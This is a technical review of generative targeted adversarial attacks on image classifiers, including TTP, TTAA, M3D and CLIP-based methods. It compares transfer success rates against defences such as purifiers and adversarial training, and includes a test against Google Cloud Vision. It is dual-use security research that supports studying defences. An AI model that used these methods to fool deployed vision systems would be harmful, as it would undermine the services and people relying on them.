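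The attack in this experiment still depends on labels, because the target images have to come from one class. Measuring how much the surrogate's labels contribute would require comparing TTP trained through MoCo with TTP trained through a supervised network of the same architecture on the same photographs. Beating GAP and CDA doesn't show that those labels are worthless. Anyone repeating the test has to train new generators, because those listed on Naseer and colleagues' project page all come from supervised surrogates.

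### Softmax over dimensions that are not classes

The earlier derivation still applies when the surrogate returns an embedding, so the loss pulls every altered image toward a compromise between two averages of the target images' softmaxed embeddings. But two embeddings can be close after softmax without being close under the similarity measure that MoCo's training uses.

MoCo's training compares embeddings by their dot products, and these stay the same if every embedding is rotated by the same angle. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary. Softmax depends on the axes, as an invented two-dimensional example shows:

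| Rotation | Target image | Altered image | Dot product | Two-way loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.924 |
| 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, 0.707) | 0 | 0.431 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two embeddings are at right angles in every row, yet the loss falls to zero. In the last row they differ by exactly 1 in both coordinates, and adding the same constant to every coordinate doesn't change the softmax output.

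Two dimensions make the problem look worse than it is. Softmax ignores only one direction, which is half of a two-dimensional space but a tiny part of one with hundreds of dimensions. If the coordinates are also small, the loss becomes quite sensible. For d coordinates near zero, it is approximately

L ≈ (1/d) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)²

where Δⱼ is the difference between the two embeddings in coordinate j and Δ̄ is the average of these differences. Apart from the one ignored direction, this is the mean squared difference between the embeddings, which is a common way to match features.

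In that case the matching loss is also very small. MoCo scales embeddings to length 1 during training and uses 128 dimensions as standard, so two embeddings at right angles would have a loss of about 2/128, or 0.016. The neighbourhood-similarity term added 0.018 in an earlier example with a batch of 20, so it could matter as much as the matching loss here.

If the embedding's coordinates were large instead, softmax would put most of the weight on the largest few, and the generator could largely ignore the others. Naseer and colleagues don't state which layer of MoCo they used or whether they rescaled its output, so it isn't clear whether the coordinates were large. An earlier layer might also have less arbitrary axes, because each coordinate there can measure how strongly one learned filter responded. Their result shows that the loss worked in their setup, but it might not work as well with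 a different embedding.

### Target classes that the surrogate never learned

A surrogate can also have labels that don't include the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, created this situation by forming 30 broad classes from ImageNet, such as "beetle" and "spider", and giving 15 to the surrogates and the rest to the unseen models. To find a substitute for each target, they passed photographs of the surrogates' classes through an unseen model and recorded its predictions. The model tended to classify insects and beetles as spiders, so an attacker who wants "spider" can push a picture toward "beetle" on the surrogate. They found that this iterative attack could reliably reach a variety of target classes. However, it needs some queries to the unseen model, which TTP's rules don't allow.

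TTP might find such substitutes without queries. A surrogate without a spider class, given photographs of spiders, would presumably divide its probability among beetles, other insects and similar classes. The matching loss would then train the generator to reproduce that division.

There are reasons to doubt that this would work well. Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks on the surrogate's inner layers seemed stronger than attacks on its final output, which is what TTP uses with a supervised surrogate. Gonçalves and colleagues report something similar for generators. Their CD-MTA takes a photograph of the target as a second input and learns to match its features in an inner layer. They compared it with GAKer, which also takes a target photograph but, as they describe it, depends on features from the surrogate's last layers. Both used 200 ImageNet classes for training. The table shows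 success rates with ResNet50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, averaged over three unseen networks per task:

| Task of the unseen classifiers | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Aircraft models | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Car models | 0.3% | 12.1% |

An attack with no effect could score up to about 0.5% on the 200 bird species and 196 car models, and up to about 1% on the 100 aircraft models, because some test pictures already show the target. GAKer therefore had almost no effect, while CD-MTA had a clear effect. The two generators also differ in architecture, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap. Even CD-MTA scores far below the 70% to 80% that TTP reaches when the surrogate and the unseen model share their classes. On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA reached 11.8%, where an attack with no effect could score 10%.

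These experiments suggest that an attacker can target a class that isn't among the surrogate's labels, but much less effectively. Every surrogate was trained on labelled photographs, so the experiments don't show that labels are unnecessary.

### Encoders trained on captions

Some later attacks replace the classifier trained on labelled images with CLIP, a pair of networks that give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP needs no fixed list of classes, but it still relies on some human labelling because captions often name what a picture shows.

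In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images, using CLIP's frozen image encoder but not the captions. The generator takes the embedding of a target image and outputs a perturbation. It is trained so that adding this perturbation to an unrelated image brings that image's embedding close to the target's. Any image can be the target, so the training images don't need class labels.

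The loss also avoids the problem with arbitrary axes. Zhang and colleagues scale the embeddings to length 1, compare them by dot product and apply softmax across the images in the batch instead of across the embedding dimensions. The correct target has to score higher than the other images, and a temperature keeps the softmax from being too flat.

They tested how well another model matched altered pictures to captions from MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs. After fine-tuning, a larger CLIP model ranked a caption of the target picture first for 4.8% of altered pictures. The rate was 12.0% when fine-tuning used additional surrogates. These rates aren't comparable with TTP's, because matching one picture's caption is a much narrower goal than reaching a class.

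The attacker still has to specify the target. *VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's released weights, notes that the generator accepts a target image but has no built-in way to aim at a particular phrase. A single image therefore replaces the folder of target-class images that TTP uses.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, specify the target by name instead. Their method, UnivIntruder, uses CLIP to compute one fixed pattern for all pictures. It compares the change in a picture's embedding with the difference between the embeddings of the target's name and the name of what the picture originally showed. The attacker therefore needs no photographs of the target, but needs a class name for every source image and the unseen model's full list of classes. Xu and colleagues report that if CLIP doesn't know the names, as few as four images per class can replace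 them, with success rates above 90%.

Xu and colleagues also tried CLIP as the surrogate for CGNC, a generator that takes the target class as an additional input. Averaged over seven families of ImageNet models, CGNC reached the target "hen" on 66.9% of pictures with a supervised ResNet50 as the surrogate, but on only 28.2% with CLIP. The surrogate's architecture, rather than its supervised training, could explain much of this gap, because their CLIP model is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, while five of the seven families are convolutional. Switching from ResNet50 to CLIP lowered CGNC's rate on DenseNets from 88.4% to 45.3% but raised it on vision transformers from 27.5% to 60.7%. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned CGNC for only five epochs from an existing checkpoint, which may have put the CLIP version at a disadvantage.

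UnivIntruder averaged 69.7% with the same CLIP model, slightly more than CGNC with the supervised ResNet50. Xu and colleagues' default perturbation budget is 32, twice the usual one, and the comparison covers a single target class. Still, the result suggests that an attack can reach an ImageNet class without a surrogate trained on ImageNet's labels, provided the attacker can name the classes.

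## 2021 to 2023: defended models

Naseer and colleagues also tested TTP on classifiers with an input filter and on classifiers trained to be more robust. The attack transferred to models with some of these defences but not others. At a perturbation budget of 16, generators trained on ResNet50 made one defended model predict the target class on 73.09% of images and another on 0.56%.

### Filtering the image first

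A filter changes every image before the classifier receives it, in the hope of removing the perturbation. Naseer and colleagues tested these filters:

- JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 50, discards fine detail that matters little to human vision. They also tested a variant of JPEG designed to protect neural networks.
- Median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the 5 × 5 block around it, so a change to a single pixel usually disappears.
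- The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a neural network that takes a perturbed image and tries to return the clean one.

The same five researchers had built NRP a year earlier, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020). They trained it on 25,000 unlabeled photographs. For each one, they computed a perturbation that moved its features in a frozen VGG network as far as possible from their original values. The purifier learned to restore both the pixels and the features, while a discriminator learned to tell purified images from clean ones. The trained purifier works in front of other classifiers without further training.

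It did very well against CDA's untargeted attack. The table shows the accuracy of an Inception-ResNet classifier that already had some protection from training on perturbed images:

| Filter | No attack | CDA, budget 8 | CDA, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 83.0% | 30.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.2% | 74.2% | 19.0% |
| Median blur, 3 × 3 | 95.4% | 77.3% | 27.7% |
| NRP | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

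JPEG and median blur made the attack more damaging, while NRP removed nearly all of its effect.

For the targeted test, Naseer and colleagues put the filters in front of VGG19 and DenseNet121. They report the success rates only in a plot, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. JPEG protected the classifiers least, and the JPEG variant for neural networks did somewhat better. NRP was the strongest defense up to a perturbation budget of 16 but "quickly breaks" at larger budgets, and median blur was the strongest near 32. TTP beat GAP and CDA against every filter.

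NRP's collapse may be due to its training, which uses perturbations only up to a fixed budget, so it isn't trained to undo larger ones. JPEG's weakness may be related to TTP's smoothing step, which favours changes that extend over several pixels. These contain less of the fine detail that JPEG discards.

Filters also affect images that nobody has attacked. Naseer and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, in percentage points:

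| Classifier | Accuracy without filter | JPEG | Median blur | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% | −6.9 | −20.4 | −2.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.7% | −5.7 | −13.4 | −2.6 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | −5.3 | −14.9 | −2.9 |

Median blur makes VGG19 misclassify another fifth of ordinary photographs, which is too many for most uses. Some of its protection may come from this loss of accuracy, since a classifier that can't recognise a real fire truck through the blur will probably also miss a pattern that imitates one. JPEG reduces accuracy about two to three times as much as NRP does and protects less.

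The attacker in these tests doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does could train a generator through a copy of it, but Naseer and colleagues didn't try this with TTP. In 2020, they had trained imitations of NRP and run an iterative untargeted attack through them. The original attack succeeded on 77.4% of images against an unprotected Inception-v3, and the adapted version succeeded on about 29% against the protected model. NRP can thus withstand some attempts to get around it, though researchers retested it with newer attacks in 2026.

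### Training the classifier differently

The other defences leave the image alone and change how the classifier learns.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to help classifiers handle natural problems such as noise, blur and bad weather. During training, the method sends each photograph through three random chains of operations, such as rotation, and blends the results with the original. It then penalises the classifier for giving different answers to the original and to two such blends.

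Stylised training removes texture as a clue to the class. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserves shapes but replaces textures. They then tested models on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% matched the shape for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 81% after stylised training.

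Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it learns. At each step, the training procedure looks for the small change δ to each image that most increases the classifier's loss, and then updates the weights θ on the changed images. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

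where x is an image and y its correct class. The radius r is the largest change that the procedure considers. It can limit the change to each pixel value, as the attacker's budget does, or the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Naseer and colleagues tested seven ResNet50 models that other researchers had trained in these ways. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean images and the targeted success rates at a budget of 16, all in per cent. It also includes results for M3D, a 2023 generator trained against two changing surrogates, which Anqi Zhao and colleagues tested on the same seven models.

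| Training of the unseen ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | CDA | TTP | TTP, four surrogates | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.5 | 59.79 | 73.09 | 88.79 | 90.09 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | 75.93 | 87.40 | 92.96 | 95.57 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 9.21 | 30.17 | 57.75 | 65.36 |
| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 74.8 | 23.89 | 45.40 | 74.95 | 67.13 |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 73.2 | 1.18 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 4.10 |
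| Adversarial, 0.5/255 per pixel value | 73.7 | 2.10 | 4.63 | 14.23 | 7.82 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel value | 72.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.24 | 0.85 |

The comparison lacks a second ResNet50 with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how well TTP transfers between two undefended networks of the same architecture. The nearest substitute is TTP's success rate of 78% to 82% on ordinary networks of other architectures. Compared with that, AugMix lowers the success rate by several points, and training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images doesn't lower it.

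Training ResNet50 only on stylised images protects it but lowers its clean accuracy by 16 points, from 76.2% to 60.2%. Adding ordinary images to the training set restores most of the accuracy but leaves the model as vulnerable as one trained normally. AugMix is the only one of these methods that raises clean accuracy, by 1.4 points. The model with a training radius of 1/255 loses 4.1 points of clean accuracy and reduces TTP's success rate to 0.56%, or about 280 of the 49,950 images for each target.

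TTP also beat CDA on a stylised model when tested with 100 target classes instead of ten, reaching 31.0% against CDA's 7.6%. The distribution-matching loss probably accounts for only part of TTP's advantage. A generator that Anqi Zhao and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, using TTP's smoothing and clipping, reached 24.18% on the stylised ResNet50, which closes 15 of the 21 points between CDA and TTP in the ten-target test.

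M3D more than doubles TTP's rate on the stylised model, but it adds little against most of the adversarially trained ones. The 21.73-point gain against adversarial training that Anqi Zhao and colleagues highlight comes from the model with a length radius of 0.1, the most weakly protected of the four. The gain on the 1/255 model is 0.29 points.

The comparison with M3D also leaves out TTP's four-surrogate version. That version beats M3D on all four adversarially trained models but loses on the other three. This may be because a pattern must be stronger to work on four networks of different depths, whereas M3D's two surrogates are both ResNet50s. Using four different ResNets as M3D's surrogates would make the comparison fairer.

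### Small training radii and a visible budget

A classifier with a radius of 0.5/255 was trained against changes of at most half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker's budget of 16 steps is 32 times that radius and 16 times the radius of the 1/255 model. The gap is even wider for the two length-based models, which were trained with radii of 0.1 and 0.5. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by 16 steps gives a length of about 24 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

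It is therefore surprising that three of the four models resist so well. Lightly trained models say little about how TTP would do against strong adversarial training, though a larger radius would presumably lower its success further. Salman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which Naseer and colleagues didn't test. Larger radii are expensive:

| Radius per pixel value | Clean accuracy of ResNet-50 |
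|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 8/255 | 54.5% |

A radius of 1/255 was nearly enough to stop TTP from reaching its target, so an operator who wanted protection from a budget of 16 might not need a radius of 16. The model may still have misclassified many of the altered images, since the targeted success rate of 0.56% counts only those classified as the target. Naseer and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy under attack.

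When the attacker's budget doubles to 32, the same light adversarial training offers much less protection:

| Training of the unseen ResNet50 | TTP | TTP, four surrogates | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 78.66% | 89.96% | 94.26% |
| Stylised images only | 41.52% | 70.70% | 81.71% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 30.94% | 58.25% | 44.48% |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 per pixel value | 46.82% | 70.22% | 65.20% |
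| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel value | 16.35% | 34.21% | 22.84% |

At this budget, pixel values can change by up to an eighth of the full range, and the changes are visible, especially in smooth areas such as sky. The rates of 70.22% and 34.21% matter where no person looks at the images, but they don't measure how well an attack works when it has to go unnoticed.

### Why adversarial training protects more

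The methods differ most clearly in that AugMix and stylised training change images at random, without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, while adversarial training looks for the change that does the most harm. Random changes to an image's 150,528 pixel values are very unlikely to resemble the perturbations that a generator finds by following gradients. A classifier can therefore learn to handle thousands of rotated or repainted pictures and still respond to a faint fire-truck pattern.

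Hendrycks and colleagues provide some evidence that robustness to image corruptions is separate from robustness to adversarial perturbations. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error over four architectures was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training barely helped against corruptions such as noise and bad weather, and AugMix gives similarly little protection against TTP.

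A second explanation builds on Ilyas and colleagues' idea that ordinary networks share faint patterns that small changes can reverse. Salman and colleagues cite work arguing that adversarially trained networks learn features that are harder to exploit and closer to those people use. If TTP's perturbations consist largely of the faint patterns, an adversarially trained network may have learned to ignore them. Training on both stylised and ordinary images does not discourage a network from using these patterns, because they still help it classify the ordinary half of its training set. This would explain why the mixture gives no protection, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on TTP's perturbations.

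Doubling the budget from 16 to 32 raises TTP's single-surrogate rate by a factor of 1.4 on the stylised model and by a factor of ten on the 0.5/255 model. The stylised model is by far the easier target at 16 but slightly the harder one at 32. Perhaps adversarial training mainly raises the strength a pattern needs before the classifier responds, while stylised training changes which patterns it responds to. A larger budget would then overcome adversarial training more easily than stylised training. This explanation is conjecture, based on two budgets and a handful of models.

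The stylised model may instead respond weakly to target-class patterns because it is worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, 40% of which it misclassifies. Lower accuracy can't explain the results for the adversarially trained models, whose accuracy is within about four points of the ordinary ResNet50's.

A simple account based on texture also doesn't explain the success rates for individual classes. On the stylised VGG16, TTP usually succeeded for Goose and almost never for Grey Owl, although both birds have distinctive plumage. This may be because the generator can draw the goose's long neck, whereas for the owl it has mainly feathers to draw, but Naseer and colleagues didn't test which parts of the perturbations the stylised models respond to.

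## 2023: learned discriminators and changing surrogates

Two generators from 2023, TTAA and M3D, reached a targeted success rate of about 68% when transferring from VGG19 to ResNet152, more than twice TTP's. TTAA makes fuller use of the target images by adding a discriminator that learns to distinguish their features from those of altered images. M3D uses no target images. It returns to cross-entropy, which Naseer and colleagues had blamed for poor transfer, and trains the generator against two surrogates that also change during training. In the M3D experiments, a plain cross-entropy generator nearly matched TTP, which makes it doubtful that distribution matching explains most of TTP's lead over GAP and CDA.

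### TTAA's three networks

TTAA (Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack), from Wang, Yang and colleagues' *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, uses both a surrogate's class scores and its middle-layer features. The paper argues that perturbations learned from class scores alone transfer poorly, even though those scores are closely tied to the target label. The middle layers of different networks respond in similar ways, so matching their features helps transfer, but it may not be enough to make a model choose the target class.

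Its generator takes a source image and returns a perturbation, which the method clips to the budget and adds to the image. The altered image then goes to two other networks:

- The label discriminator is the surrogate, an ordinary pretrained classifier. Despite its name, it stays frozen. It returns class scores and also a feature map, a grid of numbers from one of its intermediate layers.
- The feature discriminator is a small network with four convolutional layers. It receives a feature map and estimates the probability that the map came from a real target image. This network does learn during training, so it is a discriminator in the usual sense.

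Write F for the feature discriminator, r for the feature map of a target image and r′ for that of an altered image. The generator minimises

L_G = L_label + L_feature, where L_feature = −Σᵢ log F(r′ᵢ)

L_label is the two-way KL divergence between softmaxed class scores, exactly as in TTP's distribution-matching loss. The feature discriminator minimises

L_F = −Σᵢ log F(rᵢ) − Σᵢ log(1 − F(r′ᵢ))

Suppose F gives an altered image a probability of 0.2 of being a real target image. That image adds 1.61 to the generator's loss and 0.22 to the discriminator's. If the generator improves until the probability is 0.5, both values become 0.69, so the generator has gained and the discriminator has lost. The two networks take turns updating. (When the paper writes out L_F in full, it swaps the two terms, which would reward the discriminator for getting every image wrong. The paper's step-by-step algorithm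 has them the right way round.)

TTAA also uses random perturbation dropping. During training, a random mask deletes several squares of the perturbation before it is added to the image. If the generator puts most of its pattern in one corner, the mask will sometimes remove that corner and the attack will fail, so training favors patterns spread over the whole image. TTP does not train its patterns to withstand its transformations in this way.

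### A learned measure of mismatch

TTP's KL divergence is a fixed formula for comparing one altered image with one target image. A discriminator compares two whole collections of images. If p(r) is how common a feature map is among altered images and q(r) how common it is among target images, the ideal discriminator returns

F(r) = q(r) / (q(r) + p(r))

This is a standard result for discriminators that see equal numbers of both kinds. A feature map three times as common among target images as among the others gets a value of 0.75. When the two collections are identical, every value is 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess.

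The two measures can rank generators in opposite order. Take the two wolf photographs from the derivation of TTP's loss, with outputs of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) for wolf, dog and truck, and imagine a discriminator that receives these outputs instead of a feature map:

| Generator | TTP's two-way loss | −log F with an ideal discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Copies each wolf's output half the time | 0.235 | 0.693 |
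| Always gives the compromise (0.8205, 0.0924, 0.0871) | 0.111 | Grows without limit |

TTP's loss is lower for the second generator, but the ideal discriminator rejects it because no real wolf in this tiny set has that output. A learned discriminator is closer to what "matching the target distribution" usually means. TTAA doesn't fully achieve this because it keeps the KL loss, which still pulls the class scores toward a compromise.

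A discriminator that keeps learning is also harder to fool than a fixed one. The small networks in Inkawhich and colleagues' 2020 attack were trained before the attack began, so the attack could exploit their peculiarities. TTAA's discriminator receives the latest altered images at every step and can learn to reject them.

One disadvantage is that a discriminator will use any difference it finds, even one unrelated to the target class. The altered image has to stay within 16 of its source, so the discriminator may always be able to detect traces of the original. It also has only 1,300 target images to learn from. With target batches the same size as the source batches, 60 epochs over 50,000 source images would show it each target image about 2,300 times, so it could memorise them.

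Unlike TTP, the method also requires choosing which layer supplies the feature map. Wang and colleagues trained generators on several layers and chose among the layers by how well each generator did on other networks, which also appear in the main results. An attacker with no access to the unseen model couldn't choose this way, although layers that work well on some networks might also work on others.

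### TTAA's results

Wang and colleagues tested three target classes (Great Grey Owl, Goose and French Bulldog) on 10,000 images at a budget of 16. The table shows their results averaged over six unseen networks. DRA is an iterative attack designed to move each image away from the distribution of its original class.

| Surrogate | DRA | TTP, photographs | TTAA, photographs | TTP, paintings | TTAA, paintings |
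|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.5% | 36.9% | 76.0% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 82.1% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.4% | 60.4% | 70.7% | 52.7% | 61.5% |

With photographs as source images and VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTAA's average success rate was double TTP's. TTAA's highest rate was 95.13%, on DenseNet-121, where TTP reached 41.24%. DRA's average was slightly higher than TTAA's, but only because of SqueezeNet, a small network on which DRA reached 74.96% and TTAA 31.68%.

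Wang and colleagues trained the TTP generators for this comparison themselves. Their TTP reached 76.54% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while the original TTP paper's figures for the same three classes average 68.2%. Their training therefore doesn't seem to have put TTP at a disadvantage, at least with this surrogate.

Most of TTAA's gain with VGG-19 disappeared when paintings replaced photographs as the source images. Its success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 95.13% to 39.12%, slightly below TTP's 42.54%. The discriminator may be the cause, because it can distinguish paintings from the target photographs by brush strokes alone. The generator may then use its small perturbation budget to hide the brush strokes instead of adding features of the target class. TTP's loss is less prone to this problem because it compares only class scores.

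This explanation is uncertain, partly because the paper is inconsistent about the surrogates. It describes them as standard PyTorch models but later says the ones used in this test were trained on paintings. TTAA also lost only slightly more than TTP when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, so a problem with the discriminator can't be the full explanation.

Wang and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTAA reached 75.41% on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121, compared with 81.02% on the ordinary one. They do not report the training radius or clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. Naseer and colleagues found most of the adversarially trained models they tested far more resistant, so the ones Wang and colleagues attacked were probably only weakly protected.

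The ablation added one component at a time for three pairs of networks. The label loss alone had the lowest success rate, the feature loss raised it considerably, and random perturbation dropping raised it further. The results appear only as bars on a scale that ends at 80%. Since the full method reached 95.13% on one of these pairs with photographs, the ablation probably used paintings. If so, it does little to explain the much larger gain with photographs. The ablation also didn't include a generator trained without the label loss, which is TTP's original matching loss, so it can't show whether that loss still contributed once the feature discriminator was added.

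### Pattern injection

In *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, Feng, Xu and colleagues kept all three of TTP's losses and changed the generator. Some of its filters adapt to each input image. It also computes a scale γ and a shift β from the target images and uses them to replace the values X inside the generator with γ(X − mean)/(standard deviation) + β, a technique from style transfer. After training, it uses a stored average of γ and β instead of the target images. With ResNet152 as the surrogate, this generator averaged 65.4% success on six unseen networks, compared with 60.1% for TTP. With VGG16, the figures were 25.8% and 22.5%. Feng and colleagues didn't test the adaptive filters and the injected pattern separately. Success rose as they increased the number of target images from 50 to 1,000, but every rate they plotted was between 55% and 70%, so 50 images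 were enough for a usable attack. This fits the prediction that TTP's losses need far fewer than 1,300 target images, although this generator also uses those images to compute γ and β.

### M3D: attacking surrogates that learn to disagree

Anqi Zhao and colleagues began their work on M3D ("minimizing maximum model discrepancy") by asking how badly an attack that works on the surrogate can fail on an unseen model. If the surrogate fails to classify 3% of altered images as the target class, and the unseen model's predictions differ from the surrogate's on 20% of these images, then the unseen model can miss the target on at most 23%.

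The attacker can't measure the second number. So they replace it with the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in H, the set of all classifiers that do well at the original task. This gives the bound

E(b, t) ≤ Ê(s, t) + max Ê(h, h′) + Ω

E(b, t) is the average difference between the unseen model b's predictions on altered images and the target class t. Ê(s, t) is the same error for the surrogate s, measured on the training sample. The maximum runs over all pairs h and h′ in H. Ω covers the uncertainty from measuring on a sample instead of all possible images.

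An attack trained only on a fixed surrogate reduces the first term and ignores the second. M3D tries to reduce both, with one generator G and two surrogates, D₁ and D₂. There are three losses:

- The attack loss L_a is the cross-entropy between D₁'s output on an altered image and the target class, plus the same for D₂.
- The discrepancy loss L_d is the L1 distance between the two surrogates' outputs on the altered image, which is the sum of the absolute differences.
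- The clean loss L_c is the cross-entropy between each surrogate's output on an unaltered image and its correct class.

Each step first updates the generator's weights to lower L_a + L_d with the surrogates fixed, then updates the surrogates' weights to lower L_c − L_d with the generator fixed. This trains the surrogates to give different outputs on altered images while staying accurate on ordinary ones, and it trains the generator to produce perturbations that make both surrogates predict the target class.

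For example, let wolf be the target class of the invented classifier again, and treat the outputs as probabilities:

| | D₁'s output | D₂'s output | L_a | L_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the surrogates' update | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| After the generator's update | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The discrepancy loss wouldn't be enough by itself, since it is also zero when both surrogates are certain that the picture shows a truck.

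Both surrogates have the same architecture and start from the same pretrained weights, so on identical images they would initially have no disagreement to amplify. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tune one of them for a few steps first, as described in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*. They say on their code page that a single batch is enough.

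The only information M3D uses about the target is the class number, as in GAP. It never compares an altered image with a target image. It needs labelled source images for the clean loss.

### What the bound guarantees

The bound is informative only if all good classifiers largely agree on the altered images, and M3D's results show that they don't. With ResNet50 surrogates, M3D's altered images reached the target on 94.39% of attempts against DenseNet121 but on only 0.85% against a lightly adversarially trained ResNet50, although the two models have similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. If H contains both, the largest disagreement is at least 93.5%, and the bound allows for an unseen model missing the target on almost every image. Leaving the adversarially trained model out of H would tighten the bound, but an attacker who knows nothing about the unseen model can't tell whether it belongs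 in H.

The training procedure doesn't measure the largest disagreement either. It finds two particular networks with the same architecture and starting point. Other pairs of networks in H could disagree much more, so a small L_d at the end of training gives only a lower estimate of the second term.

Ω may not be small. The supplement writes it out as

Ω = 2R₁ + 2R₂ + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of images and δ the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With 50,000 images and a δ of 0.05, the last part is only 0.012. R₁ and R₂, however, measure how well the classifiers in H, and the disagreements between them, could fit random labels. Deep networks can fit random labels very well, so these two parts could be large enough to make the bound useless. The proof also treats the altered images as a fresh sample, although the generator has learned from the same source images.

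Another mismatch, between the proof and the training loss, matters less. The proof adds up errors with the triangle inequality, which holds for the L1 distance but not for cross-entropy, the loss that the generator minimises. However, the L1 distance between an output and a distribution with all its probability on the target class is 2(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability the output gives the target. This distance is never more than twice the cross-entropy, so making the cross-entropy small enough also makes the L1 distance small.

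The bound explains why success on the surrogate isn't enough and suggests an additional training objective. It doesn't guarantee success on any particular unseen model, and the evidence that M3D works comes from the experiments.

### M3D's transfer rates

M3D beat TTP on every pair of ordinary ImageNet networks. The table gives M3D's targeted success rates at a budget of 16, in per cent, with TTP's in brackets:

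| Unseen model | From VGG19 | From DenseNet121 | From ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | – | 92.73 (58.90) | 92.41 (78.15) |
| DenseNet121 | 79.46 (45.77) | – | 94.39 (81.64) |
| ResNet50 | 81.91 (45.87) | 94.23 (68.72) | – |
| ResNet152 | 68.41 (27.18) | 90.06 (57.11) | 93.85 (80.56) |
| WideResNet | 68.43 (32.63) | 90.75 (56.80) | 93.87 (78.25) |
| Average | 74.6 (37.9) | 91.9 (60.4) | 93.6 (79.7) |

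Zhao and colleagues copied the TTP figures from the original paper. They describe the test as if all 1,000 classes served as targets, which would take 1,000 generators per surrogate. Their code page lists generators for only the ten targets that TTP used, so the published averages probably cover those ten.

M3D removed 59% of TTP's failures with VGG19 as the surrogate, 69% with ResNet50 and 80% with DenseNet121, so by this measure it helped least with VGG19. The M3D paper highlights the method's gains when the surrogate and the unseen model are very different, as with VGG19 and ResNet152. Those gains are larger in percentage points, but TTP also had far more room for improvement there.

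A poor surrogate matters less than TTP's results suggested. With two changing copies of VGG19, M3D averaged 74.6%, compared with 60.5% for TTP trained on four different VGG networks. VGG19 must contain enough information for a fairly transferable attack, even though TTP's training method failed to extract it. If VGG19 responds to patterns that other networks don't, changing the surrogates throughout training may stop those patterns from lowering the generator's loss.

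When trained on ResNet50, M3D and TTP moved images out of their original class about equally often, but M3D moved more of them into the target class. Its gain therefore doesn't come only from damaging the images more. M3D's perturbations were also more recognisable to classifiers than TTP's when tested without the photographs.

### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues also submitted altered images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with its own labels. For each of five targets, they sent 100 images made by TTP and 100 made by M3D, with ResNet50 as the surrogate:

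| Target | TTP | M3D | Labels that count as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Owl | 0% | 24% | "Owl" or either of two owl species |
| Goose | 4% | 37% | The singular or the plural |
| French Bulldog | 25% | 61% | "Dog" or "companion dog" |
| Parachute | 4% | 23% | Only the target's own name |
| Street Sign | 26% | 47% | The target's own name or "signage" |

The success criterion is loose. The service returns its ten most likely labels, and an attack succeeds if any of them is on the target's list of accepted labels, even if the top label is correct. When the target is French Bulldog, "dog" is enough. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a good share of unaltered ImageNet pictures would pass for that target. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often unaltered pictures passed.

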